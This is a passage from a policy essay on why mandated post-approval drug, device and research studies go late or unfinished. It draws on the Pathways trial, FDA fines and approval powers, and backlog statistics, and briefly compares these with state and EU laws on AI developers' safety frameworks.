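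The agency also gave as a reason that releases from the plants are too small to cause an observable increase in cancer. Atomic Insights' *NRC calls off expensive search for witches*, a blog post defending the cancellation, makes much the same argument. If this is right, the study was a poor use of money from the start. But the NRC already considered the releases very small in 2010, when it asked for the study to address public concern. The estimates of cost and time were therefore new reasons to stop, but its belief that plants are safe was not.

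### The Pathways trial

In November 2025, UK regulators approved Pathways, a trial of puberty blockers for children with gender incongruence, but preparations stopped three months later. Puberty blockers suppress the hormones that bring on puberty, and gender incongruence means that the gender a child experiences doesn't match the sex registered at their birth. NHS England and the health secretary had commissioned the trial after a review led by the paediatrician Hilary Cass found the evidence for this use of the drugs very weak and recommended research.

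The trial was to randomly assign 226 children under 16 to start the drug immediately or wait a year, according to the High Court judgment in *Bayswater Support Group v Health Research Authority & anr* (Chamberlain, 2026). Researchers would compare the two groups over two years on quality of life, mental health, bone density, cognition and other outcomes. A separate group of 300 children who didn't want the drug, or weren't eligible for it, would have the same physical and cognitive measurements.

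The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) and an independent ethics committee both approved the plan for the PATHWAYS trial. In February 2026 Jacob George, the MHRA's new chief medical and scientific officer, wrote to King's College London, one of the trial's two sponsors. He proposed a minimum age of 14, closer monitoring, and stricter rules for withdrawing children who developed problems with bone density, growth, vaginal bleeding or cognitive development. The MHRA (2026) published the letter on 20 February and said its concerns were about participants' wellbeing. The Department of Health and Social Care announced the same day that preparations had stopped (*PATHWAYS clinical trial paused following new MHRA advice*, 2026).

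Barnes (2026) reported in *Inside the decision to pause the puberty blocker trial* that Cass told the Observer the decision seemed "political". Barnes had questioned whether families would be told enough about the risks, and she thought the pause might reflect proper scrutiny. But she pointed out that everything that seemed to worry the MHRA in February was known when it approved the trial. In 2025 the agency had given 19 grounds for not accepting the first application. One was that the follow-up was too short to assess long-term effects on fertility, bones, cognition and sexual function. It later accepted the researchers' answer that an NHS register would track participants into adulthood.

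The court record supports parts of both accounts. The MHRA's assessors had drafted a paper concluding that objections from a group of sceptical clinicians gave no reason to reopen the approval. George read it and disagreed, so the immediate cause of the letter seems to have been a new official rather than new medical evidence. He soon withdrew from the process as a precaution, after the health department learned of his social media posts about the rights of women and trans people.

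None of this proves his motive was political, since a new reviewer may notice a weakness that colleagues had accepted. After he withdrew, an internal MHRA group decided that the issues in his letter needed further examination, and the agency kept pressing King's on them. The MHRA's objections from 2025 also make it harder to argue that he invented the concerns.

The facts did change in March, when NHS England paused new prescriptions of masculinising and feminising hormones for under-18s while it consulted on its policy. Many participants might hope to move on to these hormones after taking puberty blockers. If they had to wait until 18, a child who joined the trial at 11 might take blockers for seven years rather than the trial's two. King's at first considered this irrelevant, but the MHRA considered it critical.

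In June 2026 the MHRA and the ethics committee approved a revised plan. *NHS puberty blocker study sets minimum ages for trans young people* (Sugg, 2026) gives the minimum ages as 11 and 12, both lower than George had proposed. The MHRA's *Update on the PATHWAYS clinical trial* also lists clearer rules for stopping treatment and more information for participants about preserving fertility. Within 15 months of the first child being assigned to a group, King's must submit plans for an extension study of children who continue on blockers after the trial.

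On 31 July Chamberlain refused a parents' support group and two individuals permission to challenge the approvals. They wanted to stop the trial, so he had to decide whether they had an arguable case that the approvals were unlawful, not whether the February pause had been political. The trial was recruiting by 20 August, according to Evangelicals Now's *Puberty blockers plan ‘devastating’* (2026), though no child was likely to receive the drug before November. The Conservative equalities spokesperson, Claire Coutinho, has asked the government to stop the trial, according to OUTinPerth's *UK High Court clears the way for puberty blocker trial to proceed*. King's says the trial will provide much-needed evidence about benefits and risks.

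### A test for a sound reason

Any organisation can call a lapse unavoidable, and outsiders often disagree about whether a study was feasible, as they did over the US government's abandoned study of Vietnam veterans and the herbicide Agent Orange. A reason deserves more trust if it meets three conditions:

- The organisation recorded it at the time of the decision, so it could not have made it up later to satisfy a journalist or a court.
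- It rests on facts that changed after the promise. Otherwise the organisation should have known from the beginning that it might not be able to deliver.
- It comes with a substitute study or an admission that the question is still open, because a good reason for stopping a study does not answer the question it was meant to answer.

Aniridia may be too rare for the study of the artificial iris to be possible. But it was just as rare in 2018, when the FDA approved the device, so the FDA and the company had reason to doubt from the start that the study they agreed to could be done.

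The National Children's Study does fairly well on these conditions. The working group's report and a webcast of the discussion were available online, according to NICHD's *NIH Director Issues Statement on National Children’s Study*. Technology and the NIH's budget had changed since 2000, but the organisers themselves had chosen the complicated sampling and the many committees. Those problems justified stopping in 2014, though they hardly excuse the $1.3 billion spent by then. The call for new designs meets the third condition. The later programme is a partial substitute because it pools existing studies instead of following one new group of 100,000 children from the womb.

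The nuclear study meets the first condition, because the NRC published its reasons when it stopped the study. It partly meets the second, since the estimates of time and cost were new but the belief that releases were harmless was not. It does worst on the third, because the NRC offered no substitute. The agency said its existing monitoring showed that the releases were too small to matter, which the people whose worries had prompted the study already doubted.

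When the MHRA paused the Pathways trial in February, it published its reasons immediately, but it had already known about the risks it named when it approved the trial, so the pause fails the second condition. The change in hormone policy in March meets that condition and gave the MHRA a sound reason to keep reviewing the trial, but it came 17 days after the pause began, so it can't explain the pause. The third condition matters less here because the trial went ahead, with better safeguards and a plan for longer follow-up.

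## The view that studies lapse because nobody enforces them

A test for good excuses is of little use unless somebody applies it. In 2015 the FDA required companies selling testosterone products to study whether the drugs cause heart attacks and other serious cardiovascular events. Several manufacturers formed a consortium to run the study. Perrigo, which sold a testosterone gel, neither joined nor started its own study, although its protocol was due in June 2016. Mezher (2018) reported in *FDA Cites Perrigo for Missing Postmarketing Requirement Deadline* that when the FDA pointed out the missed deadline, Perrigo asked the agency to waive the study because it "would pose an undue financial burden". In June 2018 the FDA sent the company a letter citing it for missing the deadline.

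On the third view, whether a study has a deadline, somebody who must answer for it, and a penalty if it doesn't happen matters more than the company's motive. Perrigo wanted to save money, as almost any company would. Peter Lurie of the consumer group Public Citizen argued in FDAnews' *CRITICS* that companies keep breaking the rules because they know the FDA will never pull a drug off the market over a late study. The view can also explain lapses by committees and agencies, which have no sales to protect.

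American drug law offers a way to test this, because Congress gave the FDA its powers one at a time.

### Promises without penalties

Before 2007, the FDA usually had to ask companies to agree in writing to do a study. From 1993 it could also require studies of drugs it had approved on early evidence, and withdraw a drug if the company didn't pursue the study diligently. Public Citizen's *The Drug Industry's Performance in Finishing Postmarketing Research (Phase IV) Studies* identified no drug that the agency had withdrawn for this reason.

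The group obtained the FDA's records through a freedom of information request. Between 1990 and 1994, the agency approved 88 new drugs whose makers had promised at least one study. By December 1999, the makers had completed all the promised studies for only 11 of these drugs (13%). No maker had done so for any of the 107 such drugs approved from 1995 onwards.

This count is harsh because it treats a drug with five promised studies as incomplete if one is outstanding. Some finished work may also have gone unrecorded, since the health department's inspector general found in 1996 that the FDA had no formal procedure for monitoring the studies. But the agency's reviewers mostly blamed the companies. In a 1998 Public Citizen survey, one reviewer asked what the FDA could do about a badly run study when "It's tough to pull a drug". Another said the agency gave up its most powerful weapon, withholding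 approval, when it accepted a promise.

A 1997 law required companies to file annual progress reports and the FDA to make the status of each study public, but it added no fines. The FDA was still writing the detailed rules in December 1999, so Public Citizen's figures can't show whether reporting helped. Lurie later complained that the FDA's published summaries didn't show the deadline for each stage or whether the company had met it.

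### The power to fine

In 2007 Congress allowed the FDA to order a safety study of a prescription drug, either at approval or later if new safety information emerged, and to fine a company that missed a milestone without good cause. FDA's *Postmarketing Studies and Clinical Trials* (2023), a draft guidance document, lists fines of up to $250,000 per violation and up to $1 million for all the violations in one proceeding. If a violation continues after written notice, the company owes $250,000 for the first 30 days. The amount then doubles every 30 days until it reaches $1 million per period, with an overall limit of $10 million.

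A company that ignored the FDA completely would reach the $10 million limit after about eleven months. At its 2025 rate of sales, Tavneos brings in that much revenue in about eight days. The FDA can also impose a much heavier penalty by declaring the drug misbranded, which makes it illegal to ship across state lines.

The FDA said publicly that it intended to take enforcement action against companies that failed to do these studies on time. In September 2017, ten years after the law passed, a spokesperson told Mezher that the agency had never fined a company for this. A search of its warning letters since 2012 found one about a required study, sent to Merck over the diabetes drugs Januvia and Janumet. The 2018 letter to Perrigo was an untitled letter, which the FDA uses for violations it considers too minor for a warning letter. Still, the agency called the gel misbranded, and its commissioner,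 Scott Gottlieb, rebuked the company on Twitter.

*FDA's Unimproved Enforcement of Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments*, which used data up to September 2018, also found that the agency had not exercised its enforcement authority. The 2023 guidance explains the fines but cites no case, so it is unclear whether the FDA has issued one since. The spokesperson said in 2017 that the agency gives companies a chance to correct the problem before it penalises them. That is reasonable if the companies then do the study, because the FDA wants the results more than the fines.

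The 2007 law did not define good cause. The 2023 draft proposes that an excuse must meet three conditions:

- it is directly related to the missed milestone
- it was outside the company's control
- the company could not reasonably have anticipated it when the FDA and the company settled the timetable.

The FDA would probably accept as an excuse that a new rival treatment had made recruitment harder, or that its own staff had been slow to comment on a protocol. It would probably reject a shortage of money, which was Perrigo's excuse, or the departure of the employee responsible. A company that buys a drug could not use the excuse that it didn't know about the study. That rule should ensure that someone remains responsible for a study when the drug is sold.

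However, the guidance was still a draft in 2023, and it doesn't cover required studies in children or the confirmatory trials that follow accelerated approval.

### Holding back approval

Fines come after a product is on sale, when the company already has revenue to pay them. In 2022 Congress gave the FDA the power to act earlier by requiring a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval. Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond (2026) write in *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*, a white paper from an institute that assesses the value of drugs, that the FDA expects the trial to have a target completion date consistent with diligent work, show progress towards it, and have begun enrolling patients. The 2022 law also requires companies to report on these trials every 180 days instead of every year, and gives the FDA a faster way to withdraw a drug.

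The law says that the FDA "may" require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves a drug, not that it "must", as experts stressed in *A Greater Power*, published in the Pink Sheet, a trade publication on drug regulation. But Richard Pazdur, who ran the FDA's cancer centre, told an audience that the agency would not approve even a safe and effective drug if its confirmatory trial was not under way, the Pink Sheet reported.

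In March 2024 the FDA declined to approve odronextamab, a lymphoma drug made by Regeneron. According to BioPharma Dive, Regeneron said the agency had found no problem with the drug's safety, effectiveness or manufacturing but wanted to see patients enrolled in the confirmatory part of its trial. Regeneron told The Hospitalist that it might be the first company turned down over the timing of confirmatory research. The FDA generally doesn't comment on applications under review, but when MDedge asked about Regeneron's statements, a spokeswoman pointed to the 2022 law.

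The FDA was more lenient with Forzinity, a drug for Barth syndrome, a genetic disease that weakens the heart and slows growth in boys. Fewer than 150 people in the United States have the disease. On approval, the drug's small maker, Stealth BioTherapeutics, would receive a voucher for a faster FDA review, which it planned to sell to pay for the confirmatory trial. The FDA granted accelerated approval in September 2025 and required enrolment to begin in early 2026. If the FDA had strictly required the trial to start before approval, the company would have had to start it before it had the money to pay for it.

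A biotechnology trade association had asked for this kind of flexibility. According to BioCentury, FDA officials feared that late starts could leave ineffective or unsafe drugs on the market for longer. Both arguments apply to Forzinity, because patients got a drug for a disease with very few treatment options, and nobody yet knows whether it helps them.

It is hard to tell how often the FDA has used the power. The FDA's *Accelerated Approval Council Activities Report CY 2025* lists 14 new accelerated approvals up to 4 December 2025 but does not show how many had a trial under way. It also mentions that the council discussed the 180-day progress reports, but not how many trials had fallen behind.

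The faster withdrawal procedure has been used in one contested case. Companies have appealed against only three proposals to withdraw an accelerated approval, according to Kaltenboeck and colleagues. Under the old rules, withdrawal took 11 months for the breast cancer use of Avastin and 30 months for Makena. Under the new rules, it took seven months for Pepaxto, a drug for the blood cancer multiple myeloma, which was four months less than for Avastin and 23 months less than for Makena.

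### Before and after the new powers

If penalties matter, more companies should have finished their studies on time after 2007. *FDA's Unimproved Enforcement* summarises a review by Fain and colleagues that found mixed results. Between 2007 and 2011, the share of studies that had not started fell from 56.7% to 43.5%, and the share completed or terminated rose from 8.8% to 16.4%. But the share that were delayed nearly doubled, from 6.8% to 13.5%. Some of the apparent progress may reflect corrections to the FDA's old records.

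*FDA's Unimproved Enforcement* compared studies opened in 2011–2014 with those opened in 2009–2010 and found no overall change. This suggests that any effect of the 2007 law came early. The comparison can't show how the studies would have gone without the law, since all of them began after it passed.

A more useful comparison is between requirements, which the FDA can penalise a company for failing to meet, and voluntary commitments. The figures below show the share of each that the FDA counted as closed by September 2018.

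| Year the study opened | Requirements closed | Commitments closed |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 72.6% | 79.5% |
| 2014 | 52.0% | 57.1% |

The newer studies had less time to finish, which would explain the fall from 2011 to 2014. Within each year, though, companies closed slightly more of the studies they could not be fined for. Requirements may well be harder, because many involve long trials to look for rare harms, while some commitments are short laboratory or manufacturing studies. The figures also count studies that companies were released from along with those they finished. They give no sign that an unused power to fine makes companies finish more of their studies, but they don't prove that penalties are useless.

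There is less evidence about the 2022 law, because many of the trials it affects are still running. Pink Sheet's *FDORA Effect?* (2024) found that 10 of the 11 new products that received accelerated approval in 2023 had confirmatory trials under way or completed at the time. MedPath's *Study Highlights Delays in Confirmatory Studies for Accelerated FDA Approvals* put the figure at about 80% for drugs approved between 2009 and 2019. If the true rate were still 80%, a result of at least 10 out of 11 would occur by chance about a third of the time. Congress also passed the law only days before 2023 began, so most of those companies must have planned their trials before then. They may have been responding to pressure from the FDA, which was already asking some companies for early trials.

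Starting the confirmatory trial early does seem to bring an earlier answer. In a study of 102 uses of cancer drugs, covered in Healio's *Confirmatory study delay after FDA accelerated approval should be 'cautionary sign'* (2025), full approval took a median of 2.78 years when the trial was already running at accelerated approval, and 5.59 years when it was not. Part of that gap is the head start itself, and companies that begin early may also have more money or study more common cancers. But there is good reason to expect a real effect, because recruitment gets harder after approval, as it did for Makena. Kaltenboeck and colleagues found that manufacturers largely welcomed the new rule for this reason.

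The rule matters most outside cancer. MedPath reports that 37% of confirmatory studies for other diseases had not begun when the drug was approved, compared with 16% for cancer. But many of those other diseases are rare, so that is also where companies can make the best case for an exception.

### Required studies in children

The Pediatric Research Equity Act lets the FDA require companies to test new drugs in children. Companies can ask for a waiver or more time, but the agency sends a non-compliance letter to any company that misses its deadline without either. According to RAPS, the FDA pressed companies in private until August 2013, when it began to publish these letters and the companies' replies. Paediatric studies are a useful test of publicity as a means of enforcement, because for years the letter was the agency's main response.

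The first letters concerned four drugs from three companies, which mostly blamed FDA red tape for the delays, according to Pink Sheet's *Pediatric Studies Delayed Mostly By FDA Red Tape, Companies Say* (2013). More than 70 other companies had avoided a letter because the FDA had extended their deadlines. Pink Sheet's *Pediatric Study Compliance Could Face Scrutiny In PDUFA Renewal* (2016) concluded that it was still unclear whether publishing letters got trials finished on time.

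*FDA's 195-entry PREA table signals tighter pediatric enforcement* (Pharma Now, 2026) reports that the list had 195 entries by May 2026, or about 15 a year since publication began. The headline treats the list's length as a sign of tougher enforcement, but a long list could equally mean that companies don't mind appearing on it. Deciding between these explanations requires knowing how many studies fell due each year and how many companies finished theirs after receiving a letter.

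Companies had finished only about a third of required paediatric studies after a median of nearly seven years. *FDA's Unimproved Enforcement* cites a finding by Wallach and colleagues that companies had fulfilled 166 of 437 postmarketing requirements in general, or 38%. The two groups cover different drugs and periods, so the small gap between the rates means little. But it fits the FDA's claim in 2016 that compliance was about the same for both, even though many of the other requirements carried the threat of a fine.

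The legal duty has still achieved a lot. RAPS quotes an FDA official who said that before this law and a companion law, more than 80% of drugs approved for adults were used in children without evidence that they were safe and effective for them. The official said the figure later fell to about 50%. The fall isn't due to the duty alone, because the companion law rewards companies for paediatric studies with extra protection from competitors.

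### Penalties or regular review

The strongest evidence that attention alone can change behaviour comes from cancer drugs. The FDA withdrew six accelerated approvals for cancer between 1999 and 2021 and has withdrawn 25 since, according to Kaltenboeck and colleagues. In most cases the company gave up the approval voluntarily when the agency asked. The increase began before the 2022 law. In 2021 the FDA's cancer centre launched Project Confirm, which publishes what has happened to each accelerated approval, and the agency had begun to review old approvals whose trials had failed. AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* reports that the time to withdraw a cancer drug without a clinical benefit had already fallen from 9.9 years to 3.6 between 2013 and 2017.

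No fine was involved, but the FDA could have started formal withdrawal proceedings if a company had refused, so regular review probably worked because there was a believable threat behind it. The FDA can also fine companies and universities up to $10,000 a day for failing to post the results of finished trials on a public register. The campaign group UAEM found that the agency had never imposed such a fine and had sent only five formal notices warning of one, but that the notices had been "highly successful". Five notices is a small number, and posting results costs far less than running a trial, but a specific warning to a named organisation still seems to do more than a general power that nobody mentions.

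Anyone who blames missing penalties also has to explain why regulators don't use the ones they have. The fines are small compared with the sales of a successful drug, while withdrawing a drug or declaring it misbranded can hurt the patients who take it. In 2016 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Exondys 51, Sarepta's drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease. According to Kaltenboeck and colleagues, Sarepta did not produce confirmatory data by the deadline and still sells the drug.

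The company did finish a confirmatory trial of Elevidys, its gene therapy for the same disease, and the trial missed its main goal. In June 2024 the FDA gave the therapy full approval anyway, against the recommendations of three of its own review teams (Anbil, 2026, *Here's How FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway Has Evolved Since '24*). The agency restricted its use in 2025, after two patients died of liver failure. Many parents had campaigned for access to Elevidys, and a regulator in that position may find reasons not to use its legal power even when that power is sufficient.

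Withholding approval avoids part of this problem, because no patient yet relies on the drug as a marketed product. It also costs the company revenue every month until it starts the trial. Of the powers Congress has given the FDA, this one best fits companies' incentives, though the Forzinity case shows how quickly hard cases lead to exceptions.

### What the law requires of AI developers

The United States has no equivalent of FDA approval for AI developers, so California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act work mainly through publication. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article drawing on work by the campaign group The Midas Project, Gallagher describes both laws as built around the developers' own safety frameworks.

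- **California's SB 53** compels adherence to the developer's own policy. It also requires a report when a large developer releases a new frontier model, with a summary of the risk assessments its framework called for. It doesn't prescribe any particular test. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.
- **New York's RAISE Act** likewise compels a published policy and adherence to it. It takes effect in January 2027, so nobody can breach it before then.
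- **Illinois's SB 315** provides for audits from 2028. An audit can check whether a developer did the tests it promised, but it doesn't replace a test that nobody promised.
- **The EU AI Act** comes closest to compelling a study. Developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks must evaluate them and carry out adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. As adopted in 2024, the Act lets the European Commission fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, from August 2026.

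Gallagher cites reports in early 2026 that Anthropic's revenue was approaching $20 billion a year. At that rate, a $1 million fine would equal less than half an hour of revenue, while a fine of 3% of annual revenue would be $600 million.

Gallagher describes several apparent breaches of developers' own policies but no penalty for any of them. One case involved a dispute over whether OpenAI had met its framework's requirements for GPT-5.3-Codex, and no independent body could settle it before the release. The Midas Project campaigns for stricter rules, so its reading of these cases is not neutral. But the companies are the first to judge their own compliance. This puts regulators in a weaker position than the FDA, which receives a drug study's protocol and final report and decides whether they are adequate.

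The state laws may not last in their present form. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, and it proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks in their place.

### Vaguer promises

Fining a company for breaking its promises gives it a reason to promise less. Suppose a developer can promise to run a particular test before every release, or promise only to "assess risks as appropriate". The specific promise earns trust from customers and governments that is worth $200,000 to the developer, but there is a 30% chance that it will miss a test. With no penalty, it makes the specific promise. If missing a test brings a $1 million fine, the specific promise has an expected cost of $300,000, so the developer does better with the vague one. A bigger fine strengthens the incentive to be vague. The public is then left with a promise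 too vague for anyone to tell whether the developer broke it.

Gallagher gives what looks like an example. Shortly before SB 53 came into force, Anthropic published a separate, thinner policy to comply with it and kept its more detailed commitments in a voluntary document. But one company's choice doesn't establish how strong the effect is. Promises can also weaken where no fine applies. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a central promise from the voluntary document, and its chief scientist blamed competition.

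Binding promises can also distort the tests. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, because finding them could have forced the company to slow down. He doesn't believe the company made unreasonable judgements as a result. A larger penalty would increase that pressure on developers that do their own testing.

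The FDA limits vagueness in required drug studies by deciding what companies must find out. A company can't satisfy a requirement with a protocol that the agency considers unlikely to produce meaningful data. But companies usually propose the timetable, and can allow themselves more time than they need. For example, Tavneos's schedule had no milestone for eight years.

The objection is therefore much stronger against laws that punish developers for breaking rules they wrote themselves than against laws that say what developers must test. Gallagher proposes that an expert body write the standards under a regulator's supervision, as with American accounting rules. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, has argued that the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, and that SB 53 is better for not trying. If he is right, a required test could soon be out of date,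 and running it would take time that developers could have used to look for newer dangers. A law could reduce that risk by setting the question and the deadline but leaving the method open, as the FDA does when it orders a study and then reviews the company's protocol.

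## How many promised drug and device studies are late or unfinished

Official and outside counts of late studies differ widely even when they start from the same data, as they did in the New England Journal of Medicine in September 2017. *The Fate of FDA Postapproval Studies* (Woloshin, Schwartz and colleagues, 2017) followed up 614 studies that companies had taken on in 2009 and 2010. After five to six years, 54% were complete, 25% were delayed or ongoing, and 20% had not started. FDA officials replied alongside the article that 88% of requirements were on schedule.

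### What each side counted

Both sides used the FDA's figures for fiscal 2015, which ended on 30 September 2015. The FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drug and Biologics Firms* (2016) lists 1,233 requirements open on that date, of which 143 had missed a milestone. The officials' 88% is the share that were on schedule.

The FDA's figure was correct, but it counted studies that weren't due to start yet as on schedule. More than half of the open requirements, 635, were for such studies. Of the other 598, which had started or should have, 24% were behind schedule.

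The 88% also excludes every study that the FDA had already closed, while Woloshin and colleagues counted all studies from 2009 and 2010 (296 and 318 respectively, according to Drug Topics' *Post-Approval Studies Aren’t Being Conducted*). The two sides disagreed less about lateness than they seemed to. Lincoln Daily News reports that 9% of the 614 studies were delayed, so most of the "delayed or ongoing" group was on time.

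The officials made three objections to the article, according to Mezher:

- It combined requirements with voluntary commitments.
- It ignored justified delays, because the FDA's reports measure every study against its original timetable.
- Its "not started" group combined pending, terminated and released studies, some of which companies might have started and later ended.

The objection about timetables applies equally to the FDA's own figure of 88%, which uses the same original dates. The other two objections are easier to judge with a later group of studies.

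### The studies of fiscal 2018

The FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms* for fiscal 2024 groups every study by the year it was set and gives its status. In fiscal 2018, the FDA set 316 requirements and companies agreed to 100 commitments. Their status on 30 September 2024, six to seven years later, was as follows.

| Status | Requirements | Commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Fulfilled | 112 | 69 |
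| Submitted | 19 | 6 |
| Ongoing | 33 | 2 |
| Pending | 13 | 0 |
| Delayed | 75 | 10 |
| Released | 64 | 13 |
| Total | 316 | 100 |

These figures support the objection about studies that had "not started". Under the critics' definition, 90 of the 416 studies belong in that group, but the FDA had released companies from 77 of them and only 13 were pending. Some of the 77 may have recruited patients before the release. If the 2009 and 2010 studies were similar, the 20% figure mostly counted releases under a misleading label.

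The objection to mixing requirements with commitments helps the FDA's case less, because mixing them makes the record look better. Companies had fulfilled 69% of the commitments but only 35% of the requirements, partly because many commitments are easier to complete. *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics*, which covers drugs approved from 2009 to 2012, found that only 33 of 331 commitments were for new clinical trials.

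The critics' completion rate is similar to the rate for the fiscal 2018 studies. The critics must have counted fulfilled and submitted studies as "completed", since their other two groups covered the remaining five labels. By that definition, companies had completed 50% of the fiscal 2018 studies, compared with 54% of the earlier ones, although they had about a year longer to finish the 2018 studies. The share delayed rose from 9% to 20%. The pandemic fell in the middle of this period and may explain some of the increase.

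The requirements column also shows why the share of studies delayed differs so much between a snapshot of open studies and a cohort followed over time. Of all 316 requirements, 24% were delayed. The share rises to 54% when counting only the 140 still open, as the FDA does for its headline figure, because that count excludes studies that companies finished.

New studies, by contrast, make delays look rarer in a snapshot because few have had time to fall behind. Of the 252 requirements the FDA set in fiscal 2024, 220 were pending and two were delayed at the end of that year. An agency that keeps asking for new studies will therefore report many of them as on schedule, even if a quarter eventually run late. Following a cohort avoids both problems but takes years to produce a useful answer.

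Even a cohort doesn't show how many companies finished on time, because a delayed study becomes "fulfilled" when the FDA accepts the report. A small group of trials suggests that late completion is common. RAPS reports that, among trials promised as commitments and with results on the public register ClinicalTrials.gov, 82% had their results posted after the scheduled submission deadline. Some of those companies may have met their deadline with the FDA, because posting results is separate from sending the agency a final report.

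### Seventeen reviews of the old backlog

The longest record of what happens to promised studies comes from a backlog that Congress told the FDA to review in 2007. The backlog is every promised study that was open when the law passed on 27 September that year, and the FDA has now reviewed it seventeen times.

The agency's drug centre started with a list of 1,643 studies from its tracking systems, but some entries were duplicates, some studies had already finished, and some had never been promised. The first review covered 1,551 studies. Of these, 39 had too little paperwork to determine their status, and another 30 were missing from the database. The contractor worked through approval letters, annual reports and correspondence, but nine studies still had no known status after the second review.

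Later reviews found more mistakes. In the fourth, staff found four promised studies that had been left out, for example because nobody had entered them in the database. In the ninth, they found that 12 studies marked as fulfilled had actually been released, and that one marked as released had been fulfilled. These errors affected few of the about 1,550 studies on the list, but they show that a study could go missing from the official count through a clerical error. The annual review does not cover studies required since the 2007 law.

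The drug centre's figures changed as follows.

| Review | Fulfilled | Released | Submitted, awaiting a decision | Other open studies | Status unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 209 | 47 | 565 | 661 | 69 |
| Third | 701 | 191 | 197 | 461 | 0 |
| Seventh | 1,018 | 327 | 30 | 179 | 0 |
| Seventeenth | 1,119 | 406 | 9 | 19 | 0 |

Much of the rapid early progress came from the FDA working through its backlog of study reports. Between the first and third reviews, the number of fulfilled studies rose by 492, while reports awaiting a decision fell by 368. Many companies had evidently done the research before the reviews began.

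By the end of December 2024, companies had fulfilled 72% of the 1,553 studies listed, the FDA had released them from another 26%, and 28 studies were still open. Half of those 28 were delayed, more than 17 years after the law passed. Two were still pending, but not necessarily because a company had failed to act. When the FDA approves a treatment for, say, a chemical attack based on animal tests, the company can do the promised study in people only if such an attack happens.

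The FDA reports that 98% of the drug centre's backlog is closed, including studies that were released rather than completed. In 2023 the centre released four studies and closed three as fulfilled, according to FDA's *The Sixteenth Review of the Backlog of Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments*. In 2024 it closed five as fulfilled and released none.

The FDA's biologics centre, which regulates vaccines among other products, has released companies from only two of its 83 old studies. This suggests that the drug centre's 26% release rate isn't inevitable, though it doesn't prove that the drug centre has been too lenient, because the two centres oversee different products and studies.

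### What a release shows

A release means the FDA no longer expects the company to do that particular study, but it doesn't show whether the company ever started the study or whether anyone answered the question it was meant to answer.

According to the fiscal 2024 report, the FDA closed 237 requirements that year. Companies had fulfilled 156 of them, and the FDA released them from the other 81. Of those 81, the agency replaced 19 with revised requirements, so the companies still had work to do. In the other 62 cases, the study was no longer feasible or the product was no longer on the market.

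A replacement study can be an improvement if the original design was poor. But it has its own schedule, and because the FDA generally measures delay against each requirement's original dates, the replacement can presumably count as on time even if the study it replaced was years late.

Among the remaining 62, one company might have tried hard to find patients with a very rare disease, while another might have waited until a rival treatment made the trial impossible. A study might also have become pointless because the company withdrew a drug that didn't work. Mezher reports that Woloshin and colleagues asked the FDA to publish its reason for each release. Without those reasons, outsiders can't tell whether a release was based on facts that changed after the promise or on facts the company knew from the start.

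For the old backlog, the completion rate depends heavily on how many of the releases were justified. If all 406 released studies had become impossible or useless, companies completed 1,119 of the 1,147 that were still worth doing, or 98%. If none of the releases were justified, the rate is 72%. The true rate is probably somewhere in between, and the published totals can't narrow it down much.

### The latest counts

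Press coverage made the fiscal 2024 report sound better than it was. Eglovitch (2026) wrote in *FDA finds most postmarketing requirements, commitments progressing on schedule* that 1,147 of 1,636 applications with open requirements "were submitted on time", but the 1,636 are individual requirements, not applications. The open requirements and commitments together belonged to 826 applications from 402 companies.

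Of the 1,147 studies, 616 were pending and 346 were running on schedule. Companies had submitted final reports for only 185. Some of those reports may have been late, because the FDA classes every submitted study as on schedule regardless of when the report arrived.

Another 485 requirements were delayed, more than were on schedule. The share behind schedule was 48% if pending studies are excluded, as in the 2015 figures.

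Some of these labels may also be out of date, because the FDA uses the most recent information it has when a company's annual report is missing. Companies owed the FDA annual reports on 750 applications that year, and 101 never arrived.

The official share of requirements on schedule has fallen since the 2017 dispute, to 70% by 2024. It was 88% in fiscal 2015, 85% in 2016 according to BioCentury's *Postmarketing study delays increase, but Gottlieb hopeful on progress* (2018), and 81% in 2017 according to American Pharmaceutical Review's *Statement by FDA Commissioner on Industry Accountability for Post-Marketing Studies*.

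The FDA reasonably warns against reading these figures as a trend, because the set of open studies changes every year. The agency's power to order safety studies dates from March 2008, so the oldest studies ordered under it were seven years old in 2015 and sixteen in 2024. Late studies stay on the list after those finished on time have left, so the share that is late should grow for some years even if companies behave no differently. The FDA was collecting voluntary commitments long before 2008, and the share of those on schedule shows no such decline. It was 77% in 2016 and 80% in 2024.

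Still, an ageing list may not explain all of the increase in delays. Excluding pending studies, the share of requirements behind schedule doubled from 24% in 2015 to 48% in 2024. The fiscal 2018 studies also had worse delays than those of 2009 and 2010 at a similar age.

Two newer counts appeared in 2026. KFF Health News based its count on the FDA's public database, which it downloaded in August. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Study*, describes the other, for which Maximilian Siebert of the Harvard-MIT Center for Regulatory Science and his colleagues looked for the results of trials promised at approval.

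| Count | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FDA, September 2024 | 2,022 open requirements and commitments | 563 delayed |
| KFF Health News, August 2026 | Drug and biologic studies in the FDA's public database | Almost 600 delayed, for almost 350 products |
| Siebert and colleagues, in Al-Faruque | 88 trials of 59 drugs approved from 2016 to 2023 | 76 completed by the end of 2023 |

The FDA says its annual figures can't be compared with the public database, which contains only some of the studies and leaves out statuses that staff haven't yet checked. The difference between 563 and almost 600 therefore doesn't show an increase. But two counts of delayed studies, made nearly two years apart and from different extracts of the agency's records, were both close to 600, so that figure is probably about right.

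KFF Health News also found that more than 250 of the almost 600 studies originally had final reports due before 31 July 2026. The others had missed an earlier milestone, such as a date for finishing recruitment, and some may yet catch up. The figure of 250 is therefore the better estimate of how many final reports are overdue, although the FDA had granted extensions for some of them.

### Studies in children

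The rate varies widely with the FDA's reason for requiring the study. The fiscal 2024 figures for each reason are below.

| Reason for the requirement | Open | Behind schedule | Share behind |
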